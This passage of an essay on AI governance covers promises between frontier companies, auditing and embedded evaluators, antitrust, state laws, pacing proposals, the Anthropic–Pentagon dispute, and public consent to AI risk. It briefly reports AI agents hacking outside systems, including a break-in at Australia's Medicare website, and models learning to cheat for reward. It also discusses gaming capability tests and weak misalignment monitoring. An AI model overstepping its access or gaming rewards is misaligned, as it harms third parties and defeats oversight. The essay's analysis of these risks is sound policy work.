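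The person who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it. If I promise to help you move house, you can let me off, but your neighbour can't. So it matters whom the six companies made their promise to. If they made it to Trump, he could release them, and if they made it only to each other, they could agree to drop it. But they wrote that the checks would give "each company, its customers, and the public" confidence in the technology. If the promise was also made to the public, neither a president nor the companies can cancel it on everyone else's behalf, and a citizen who has never bought an AI product is entitled to complain if a company breaks it.

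Complaints alone do little to deter people from breaking a commitment. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume describes two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Both would gain by helping each other with the harvest, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so both lose their crops. Hume thought promises solve this problem because someone who breaks one risks never being trusted again. That risk is a strong deterrent for farmers who need each other every year, but a weaker one if a single harvest could make a farmer rich for ever, as some people believe winning the AI race could do for a developer.

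Hume's farmers can also see whether the neighbour has turned up. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the four steps do not include publishing the results, so a customer or rival may never learn what the auditor found.

American law may give the promise a little more force. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. It might take the same view of a company that advertised audits it had never commissioned. It would find it much harder to act against a company that hired a lenient auditor and truthfully advertised the audit.

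### How large must a penalty be?

The earlier example of two firms competing for a prize worth 100 shows how large a penalty it takes to make a commitment hold. If its rival is careful, a firm that would lose 50 in a disaster expects 54 from hurrying and 50 from being careful, so the expected penalty for hurrying has to be more than 4. If the rival hurries, the firm expects 14 from hurrying and 6 from being careful, so the expected penalty has to be more than 8.

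A penalty between 4 and 8 therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the penalty is above 8, each firm does better by being careful, whatever the other does. The penalty could be a fine, lost customers, a lawsuit or the resignation of valuable staff.

A penalty's deterrent effect depends on its size multiplied by the chance that someone discovers the shortcut, so inspections and penalties achieve little without each other. If outsiders discover one shortcut in ten, the penalty has to be more than 80 to average more than 8 per shortcut. If they discover eight in ten, any penalty above 10 is enough.

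Inspection can also help without penalties if both firms want to be careful and their only problem is distrust. The two developers who matched only the testing they could see cut their own testing from twelve weeks to less than six in four rounds. If an inspector had let each see 99% of the other's testing, they would still have been testing for about eleven and a half weeks after four rounds.

### Evaluators inside the company

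Amodei's September essay proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei writes that it has since begun working with such evaluators. Unlike an outsider who receives only a finished model, an embedded evaluator might find out that managers cancelled a test the day after a competitor's announcement.

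But a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, and they may soften their reports to avoid that. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this problem by stationing its own inspectors at power plants, so a plant's owner can't replace one who is too strict. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, which would at least stop a company from ending the arrangement whenever it became awkward.

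In October 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator, showed what outside review can do by publishing its assessment of part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

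Anthropic had shown METR examples that it left out of the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review therefore gave outsiders information they could not have found in Anthropic's own publication. It also gave them a reason to expect that the reassurance would not last. If a model is safe mostly because it is not very capable, each advance in the race removes some of that safety.

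Anthropic deserves credit for giving an outsider the material for such an unflattering review. It could lose business as a result, because a customer comparing two companies may prefer the one that published nothing. Requiring every frontier company to accept a similar review would remove that disadvantage. Anthropic was also free to disagree with METR's findings and carry on, and an auditor hired under the accord will have no more power to stop a release than METR had.

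### Employees who object

Employees often know about a shortcut before any evaluator does, and a company in a race can't easily spare them. More than a thousand of them, some very senior, were worried enough to sign the July 2026 petition. But they asked the government to act and did not commit to refusing any work. Not all of them were defying their employers, since Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios.

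A refusal would put more pressure on a company, but employees who refuse face a smaller version of their employers' problem. An engineer who refuses alone may lose her job and achieve little. If a hundred engineers agreed to refuse only once all hundred had signed, none of them would have to go first. This works only if they can talk to each other freely, and managers have some control over that.

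Objecting inside the company is safer, but managers can ignore it. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote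 that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. An AI company has good reasons to guard its information, since details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and a sincere safety researcher can still break a reasonable rule. But whatever OpenAI intended, colleagues who watched this happen may decide it is safest to tell evaluators very little. Embedded evaluators would then learn much less from staff, even with access to the building.

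A company could reduce the danger by agreeing with the evaluator in advance on what staff may disclose, and by letting someone outside the management chain decide disputed cases. California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers at frontier companies. Legal protection makes it less risky for employees to report a danger, so a company's shortcuts are more likely to be exposed.

### Agreements between rivals

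Companies that would each slow down if the others did could sign a contract to do so, but American competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less or delay new products closely resembles what a cartel does.

Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled on an ethical code that forbade professional engineers to compete on price. Their society argued that engineers who had to offer the lowest bid would cut corners and endanger the public. AI companies now make the same argument about speed. The court rejected it, holding that defendants cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition is itself harmful, and that Congress must decide whether competition in a particular industry endangers people.

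This may seem perverse in a dangerous race. Heath's petrol stations have to compete because drivers benefit from lower prices, but nobody outside the AI companies benefits if two of them skip their tests. Yet if the companies could decide for themselves when competition had become too dangerous, they would be tempted to use safety as an excuse to limit it. Suppose four developers agree to delay their next models for six months and keep charging high prices for the old ones. A customer could not easily tell whether the delay was meant to prevent a disaster or protect profits.

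The law leaves more room for cooperation that doesn't restrict what companies sell. Rivals can generally share methods for finding dangerous behaviour or develop a common safety test, if they don't use their meetings to divide up the market. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. The regular meetings planned under the accord probably fall in this category if the companies discuss standards. An agreement on when to release models would be legally riskier for them, even with an official present, because official encouragement doesn't by itself make an unlawful agreement lawful.

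A 1961 Supreme Court case about railways created an exception to competition law that lets rivals petition the government together, even for a law that would restrict competition. So even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cannot agree among themselves to slow down, they can jointly ask Congress for a law that requires them to.

### State laws

Three American states have already turned some of the companies' voluntary practices into duties. The Paypers' report on New York's law and an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster describe the main ones:

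| Law | Takes effect | What large frontier developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and respect protections for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, and from 2028 an independent audit every year |

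A law helps a careful company because its competitors have to meet the same requirements. A developer that voluntarily reports its accidents may look more accident-prone than a rival that hides them, but a law that makes both report removes that disadvantage. Illinois will also require audits, whether or not a company still feels bound by the accord.

The fines are too small to matter much by themselves. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. If the prize of 100 in the two-firm example stands for $1 trillion, the smaller of the two penalties needed, 4, is $40 billion, which is 40,000 times that fine. The law will have to work mainly by informing people who can hurt a company more than the state can, such as customers, investors and anyone with grounds to sue. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the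 risks would take robust legal liability as well as regulation and a change in the race itself.

New York's law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so Jack Clark's objection that its fines could threaten smaller companies mostly no longer applies. None of the duties in the table limits how fast a company may develop AI. A state can also do little about a foreign developer whose model anybody can download.

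Congress could also override the state laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a White House proposal to replace state AI laws with federal standards without creating a new regulator. It was still a proposal in July 2026. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and thinks complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but would let federal law override the states on more ordinary matters such as labelling AI-generated content.

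### Two proposals for slowing down

On November 30, 2026, both leading companies made proposals about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing of the whole frontier. The speed limit would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to research more capable ones.

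Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company could pass one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Such an agreement could break competition law unless the government takes part. Amodei's proposal for a statute avoids this problem.

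The proposals also require different measurements. Amodei's waiting period is measured in time, so an inspector has to establish only when a company finished a model and when its researchers started using it, though the company might still argue about what counts as a new model. Altman and Brockman's proposal requires a measure of ability, and they suggested one from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

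To calculate perplexity, you show the model a text and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. You then take the geometric mean of those probabilities and divide 1 by it:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is an attractive measure because it takes little compute and has fallen steadily as models have improved.

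Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

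The last objection is the most serious because it concerns what honest companies would do. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into networks without making it better at predicting the next word of a novel. If the law set a minimum perplexity to stop models from becoming too capable, a company could stay above the minimum and put its money into reinforcement learning. The race would continue, but perplexity would hardly measure the progress. Models trained this way also sometimes learn to cheat to get the reward.

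A company could also game a perplexity test by submitting a version of its model that predicts slightly worse than the one it uses. Perplexity is also a poor measure of how close a model is to human ability, because people are bad at predicting the next word. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models did it better than people.

Kaplan's objections suggest that one number is not enough to set limits on ability, though they don't defeat the idea of such limits. Regulators could combine perplexity with tests of practical skills and records of how much computing power a company used. A waiting period works even if nobody agrees on how capable a model is.

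Lifland thinks that Amodei's plan relies too much on what America can do alone. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing. Trump agreed with China in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he told reporters that he had not wanted to do anything, "because we're leading".

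### The duty to ask for rules

Frontier companies say that they ought to be more careful, that they can't be while their rivals hurry, and that they could be if everyone had to slow down. If all this is true, each company has a duty to help bring about rules that bind everyone, though companies don't always draw this conclusion.

Being unable to meet an obligation now doesn't remove the reason to become able to meet it. Someone who owes £10,000 and has £50 cannot pay today. She is not at fault for that, but she would be if she turned down every job she was offered. A company that cannot safely slow down alone is in a similar position. It owes the public more care than it is giving, and it has to work towards a situation in which it can provide that care. Hobbes similarly required a constant effort to make peace safe for everyone.

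Competition doesn't excuse a company from this duty to lobby, because lobbying costs little and competition law allows rivals to petition the government together. If a company opposes a rule that would create the conditions it says it needs to slow down, we have reason to doubt that it ever wanted to.

A company can fairly object to a badly written bill, such as one that requires a useless test or bans publishing research that makes everyone safer. But it should then propose a replacement that protects people at least as well. If it objects to every bill and never drafts a better one, it starts to look like it is trying to avoid rules altogether.

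Another worry is that big companies will ask for rules that mainly hurt small ones. Google could easily afford a $50 million licence that would bankrupt a start-up. But a company's duty is to seek rules that restrain its own dangerous conduct, and a law can exempt small developers, as New York's does. A waiting period would set back the leading companies most, because they have the most capable models to use in their research. So when they ask for one, it's harder to accuse them of trying to shut out newcomers.

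The hardest objection is that a national law doesn't bind foreign rivals. This is a reasonable concern if the law would give the lead to a developer in another country. But American companies mostly cite each other's progress when they explain why they can't wait, and a domestic law would address that part of the pressure. To reduce the pressure from foreign rivals, a company could support negotiations with China, as Amodei does. The objection supports seeking an international agreement as well as a national law, but it doesn't justify opposing audits or incident reports, which slow a company down very little.

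### What have the companies asked for?

Max Tegmark has complained that the companies stalled regulation, which amounts to accusing them of failing in this duty. He told Axios that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had always talked the most about safety.

Amodei says Anthropic has always argued for well-considered regulation, even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or trying to capture the regulators for doing so. In 2025 he publicly opposed an attempt to block state AI laws when there was no federal law to replace them. OpenAI has usually said it supports rules but wants them to be federal, so that companies do not face a different law in each state. In July 2026 Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need for pacing.

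The fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024 is a useful test because the bill would have required the largest developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should deal with such risks. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred, and then wrote to the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

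Two years later, OpenAI, Google and Meta promised in the White House accord to hire outside auditors, as the bill would have required them and their competitors to do. They may have changed their minds after the accidents of 2026, and some of their objections concerned other parts of the bill. But they can't reasonably claim that nobody offered them a common rule on audits.

OpenAI's preference for federal rules would be more convincing if its leaders had always worked for strong ones. Greg Brockman signed the accord and co-wrote the November proposal for limits on AI, but he was also one of the main donors to the political fund that opposes AI regulation. People can change their minds, and an executive's donation is not a company decision. Still, anyone who helped pay for a campaign against regulation and now believes the world needs limits has a particular responsibility to undo the campaign's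 effects.

Tegmark's charge is fair for the industry as a whole but too sweeping for Anthropic. Anthropic wrote an equivocal letter on SB 1047, and Clark criticized the RAISE Act, but the company also endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and proposed federal rules that would slow its own research. No one can know whether Congress would have acted if all the companies had asked. Trump promised on the day of the accord never to "stifle" the technology, which suggests that getting Congress to act might have been hard.

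All six companies could easily show that they are sincere about the accord by asking Congress to require its four steps of every frontier developer, including those that did not sign. They have written that it may make sense to turn the steps into law, and the task force's report is due around the beginning of February 2027, just after the last of their deadlines. Such a law would not put a company that already pays for an auditor at a disadvantage, because its rivals would have to pay for one too.

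## Who has the right to decide how advanced AI is built and used?

Suppose a frontier company meets every ethical demand. It finishes its tests even though a rival is about to launch, hires a strict auditor and asks Congress to bind it by law. Then its board appoints a new chief executive who thinks all this is a waste of time. The appointment makes people outside the company less safe, and they had no say in it.

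If the public's main protection is the good character of a developer's leaders, that protection depends on who those leaders are and who can remove them. The question of how a company ought to behave then becomes a question of who should control it. This is a matter of legitimacy, which means having the right, and not just the power, to make decisions that bind or endanger other people. Good judgment alone does not give anyone that right, just as knowing more than you do about children's sleep does not entitle your neighbour to walk into your house and put your children to bed.

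In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department fought over this kind of right, and each accused the other of claiming too much of it.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic that autumn to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

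In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two refusals. He considered domestic mass surveillance incompatible with democracy. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought the law had not caught up with this. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, mainly because today's models are too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

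The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the military had no interest in either use, as DW reported. The two sides were therefore arguing mostly about who would make the final decision. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

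Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he was applying the label and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that allows the military to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". But OpenAI provides them only through the cloud, partly to keep them out of autonomous weapons, and runs its own software to check that nobody crosses its "red lines". OpenAI (2026) argued that its agreement therefore had more guardrails than Anthropic's, and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". According to TechRound, Google also gave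 the Pentagon more access to its models. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that by the end of August, the Pentagon's AI portal offered ChatGPT and xAI's Grok alongside Google's Gemini.

OpenAI may have more practical control over the military's use of its models than Anthropic had. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contracts. It could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. OpenAI runs its checks itself, but it agreed in writing that the military may use its models for any lawful purpose, which was the concession Hegseth wanted.

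### Two courts

A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that Hegseth had applied the label under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the two labels in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one in March, although the Pentagon remained free to use other suppliers, as Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* notes. Lin made a final ruling for Anthropic on August 27. In Washington, a federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the other label and upheld it 2–1 on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning of the majority and the dissent.

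| Point in dispute | Judge Lin in California | The majority in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | The risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system | The risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, and nothing suggested that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | No, only what Anthropic does to Claude |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
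| Result | Label unlawful | Label lawful |

The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not do so. She also noted that on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The Washington majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude by training it, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

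After Lin's ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). In September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels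 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google had also filed a brief for Anthropic, although their employers were taking over its work (docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

### Should a supplier have a veto?

The government's best argument is that an elected government should not take orders from a supplier. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. If the makers of fuel, steel and software could each rule out operations they disliked, contractors would decide how a country may defend itself.

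They would also draw their lines in different places. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite internet near Russian-occupied Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. People who admire Anthropic's refusal might not want Musk, who also founded xAI, to have the same power over the American military. Michael also claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military could phone them if it needed an exception, but a commander under missile attack could not rely on that.

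Anthropic's best argument is that nobody has to help with what they think is wrong. A pacifist printer may turn down an order for recruitment posters, and the army can then go to another printer. Declining work is different from giving orders, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes the military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. The lawfulness of a use does not settle whether a company should help with it, since a government can do a great deal of harm before legislators notice a gap in the law.

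Both arguments can be right, since the Pentagon may choose a supplier that accepts its terms and Anthropic may decline to be that supplier. But neither argument supports Hegseth's attempt to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge in Washington, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, suppliers are no longer free to decline the Pentagon's terms.

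The case would be harder if only one company could provide what the military needed. If Claude were the only system able to detect a certain kind of missile attack, Anthropic's refusal would come close to a command, because the government would have no alternative. Congress might be justified in compelling the company to help, with fair payment and a right to appeal, but that would be very different from a three-day ultimatum by one official. When several companies are at the frontier, the government can turn to another one, which makes a refusal easier to defend but less likely to achieve anything.

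### Who agreed to the risk?

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, and Amodei appealed to democratic values. But most of the people advanced AI endangers have never had a say in its development. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of talking about democracy while releasing extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent.

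The argument from consent begins with the idea that seriously endangering someone without permission normally wrongs them, even if no harm follows. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. He has seriously wronged her even if the chamber is empty and she sleeps on.

AI developers can't easily deny that they are putting people in danger. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that about 80 of the 261 pages in Anthropic's share prospectus concern risks, including catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Investors who read those pages can decide not to buy shares, but everyone else faces the same danger without being offered a choice.

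Using AI does not show consent to its risks, though a developer might argue that it does. Someone may use a chatbot to write job applications without agreeing to a risk of extinction, and refusing to use one would not protect her from it. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume rejected a similar argument that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He compared this to telling a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep that he accepts the captain's authority because he does not jump into the sea.

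### Is AI like driving?

The usual reply is that ordinary life is full of risks nobody agreed to. Decker made this point about driving when he argued against a halt to AI. Power stations also pollute the air, and planes occasionally crash into houses. If everyone at risk had a veto, we would have to give up cars, power stations and planes.

This defeats the demand for everyone's individual consent, but the risks of AI development are less mutual than those of driving. In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that it is fair for people to expose each other to roughly equal risks, as drivers do, but that someone who creates a much greater danger than he faces from others owes them more. Anthropic and OpenAI may endanger a farmer in Kenya who poses no comparable danger to them.

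The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that we may expose a person to a risk if doing so is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Roads arguably pass this test, since even people without cars need ambulances and food deliveries. AI could pass it too, if it brought cheap medicine to everyone and those at risk had some say. For now, investors and paying customers stand to gain first, while everyone bears the worst risks.

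The two risks also differ greatly in size. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, or about 67 years of road deaths. If the chance is one in a million, the average is only 8,000, so the comparison depends heavily on an estimate that nobody can check.

Legislators, not car makers or drivers, decide how much danger on the roads is acceptable. They set speed limits, require licences and insurance, and can lose their seats if voters dislike the result. The comparison with driving therefore supports public control of AI better than it supports company control.

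A stronger reply is that delay endangers people too. A patient with a fatal illness never agreed to wait longer for a cure that AI might find. She may gladly accept a risk that her healthy neighbour finds outrageous. But the company has no more right to decide for the neighbour than the neighbour has to decide for the patient. When people disagree this much about a danger they must all face, they need a shared procedure for deciding what to do, with accurate information and a chance to change their minds later.

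### Polls and a proposed ban

Opinion polls cannot replace such a procedure, but they are evidence against any claim that people have silently agreed. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on October 8, 2026, found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. A Quinnipiac University poll that September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Our World in Data reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

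A government cannot determine what to do from these answers alone. People can worry about a technology and still want it, and neither result measures how much they would give up for slower progress. A respondent who thinks AI is moving too fast may want anything from more testing to a complete halt.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again called for a ban. The bill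 has not become law.

Even someone who thinks the bill is badly written can agree that Congress is a better place than a company boardroom to decide whether anyone may build superintelligence, because members of Congress have to defend their votes in public. If Congress debated the ban and rejected it, developers could better claim to have Americans' permission than they can when Congress says nothing, though a majority vote would not entitle them to do anything they like to the minority.

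Americans are only about 4% of the world's people. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox. Australians cannot vote in American elections, so an American law would have left them out even if it satisfied every American voter. To have a say, they need their own government to act, through an international agreement or rules on which models companies may offer in Australia.

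### Good rulers or good laws

Developers could answer that ordinary voters and their representatives know too little to make such decisions. In Book VI of the *Republic*, Plato imagines a ship whose crew fight over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate. They dismiss the one real navigator as a useless stargazer. Plato thinks cities are governed much like this, and that their troubles will not end until philosophers rule them.

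Few members of Congress could explain how engineers train a language model, but knowing how to build one is different from knowing how much danger other people should accept for its benefits. Airline passengers similarly choose where they fly, even though they should not vote on how to land the plane.

Plato also asked far more of his rulers than anyone asks of an AI executive. They had to study and serve the city until the age of fifty before governing. They could own no land, gold or private house, because he feared that property would turn them from guardians into masters. This rule would disqualify founders who hold billions of dollars in shares.

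In a later dialogue, the *Statesman*, Plato compares law to the written instructions a doctor leaves before going abroad. If the doctor comes home early and finds that the patient needs something else, he would be silly to insist on the old instructions. A perfect ruler would similarly do better without laws. But cities do not produce such rulers the way beehives produce queens, so Plato concludes that people should settle for the second-best option of keeping to their laws.

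In the third book of his *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether it is better to be ruled by the best man or the best laws. A ruler can respond to cases that the law does not cover, but desire distorts the judgment of even the best people, and laws are free of it. He adds that patients who suspected an enemy of bribing their doctor would rather follow the textbook. People might likewise prefer a clumsy rule for testing AI to the judgment of a brilliant executive whose fortune depends on the launch date.

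Aristotle also doubts that makers are always the best judges of what they make. The person who lives in a house can judge it better than the builder, and a guest judges a dinner better than the cook. Likewise, a nurse who works with an AI model all day may notice harm that its developers didn't think to test for. Aristotle warns that even if a king is excellent, his children may not be, and he will probably leave them the throne anyway. Similarly, whoever takes over a frontier company from its founders inherits the models and computers, whether or not they share the founders' scruples.

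Aristotle allows an exception for someone so far above everyone else in virtue that the rest should gladly obey. This exception is a problem in AI because several founders have thought something like this about themselves. For everybody else, he recommends that laws rule wherever they can and that officials decide the details as servants of the law. Congress can't rewrite technical standards every month, but it can decide who sets them, who inspects the companies and how to remove an inspector who does the job badly.

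### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to want such laws even if every developer behaves perfectly. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The master may never give a cruel order, but he could give one at any time, and the slave could do nothing about it. Pettit calls this domination, which means having the power to interfere in other people's lives as one pleases, whether or not one uses it.

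One of Pettit's examples is Nora, from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband adores her and lets her do nearly everything she wants, but under the law of the time she can do it only because he allows it. Pettit thinks this kind of dependence makes people flatter whoever has power over them and try to anticipate what that person wants. Independent researchers who need a company's permission to study its models may be in a mild version of Nora's position.

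Some philosophers object that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, a slave whose master was 99.9% certain to remain kind would be almost as free as anyone else. That seems wrong, but the objection is stronger when applied to AI. Unlike a master, a developer that might cause an accident cannot choose whom to hurt, so endangering people is not quite the same as dominating them. Pettit's idea fits better if a company can decide alone how much danger everyone else must live with, or if it has AI that could overpower any government that tried to restrain it.

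On Pettit's view, a law does not dominate people if they share control over it, for example by voting, challenging officials and appealing to independent courts. A company's promise gives outsiders no such control, so Anthropic could rewrite its promise to pause without their consent.

The judges in Washington reasoned similarly about the military. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the Pentagon need not depend on them. Henderson's dissent applies the same worry to the government, because a contractor that can do business only while it pleases the defense secretary also has a master. Pettit warns against domination by both private parties and the state, and would not accept one as the remedy for the other.

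### A foundation and a trust

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to give people other than their investors final authority over the company. OpenAI started as a non-profit, and its board kept control when it created a business to raise money. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but staff and investors could make doing so too damaging to the company.

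Since a reorganisation in October 2025, OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has owned about a quarter of the business and can appoint and dismiss its directors. At the time, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so they would mostly have been supervising themselves. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained some firmer conditions. On questions of safety, directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits, and a safety committee can stop a release. Because both attorneys general are elected, voters have a small and very indirect influence over OpenAI.

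Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees can choose a majority of the company's directors but hold no shares in it, much as Plato's guardians owned nothing so that they could govern fairly. But the trustees choose their own successors, and Anthropic originally said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

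Both arrangements could protect a company's mission from investors who want faster profits, which is valuable in a race, but neither makes the company answer to the people it endangers. If the trustees decided that a 5% risk of catastrophe was acceptable, nobody outside could dismiss them for it. Anthropic could let a public body choose some of the trustees, and the trustees could publish their reasons for major decisions. The public would then have more control than it has now, though less than a law would give it.

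Some companies have not gone even this far. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta. Under the White House accord, a committee of each company's directors will receive the safety auditors' reports. At Meta, Zuckerberg could therefore replace the directors who are supposed to check on him.

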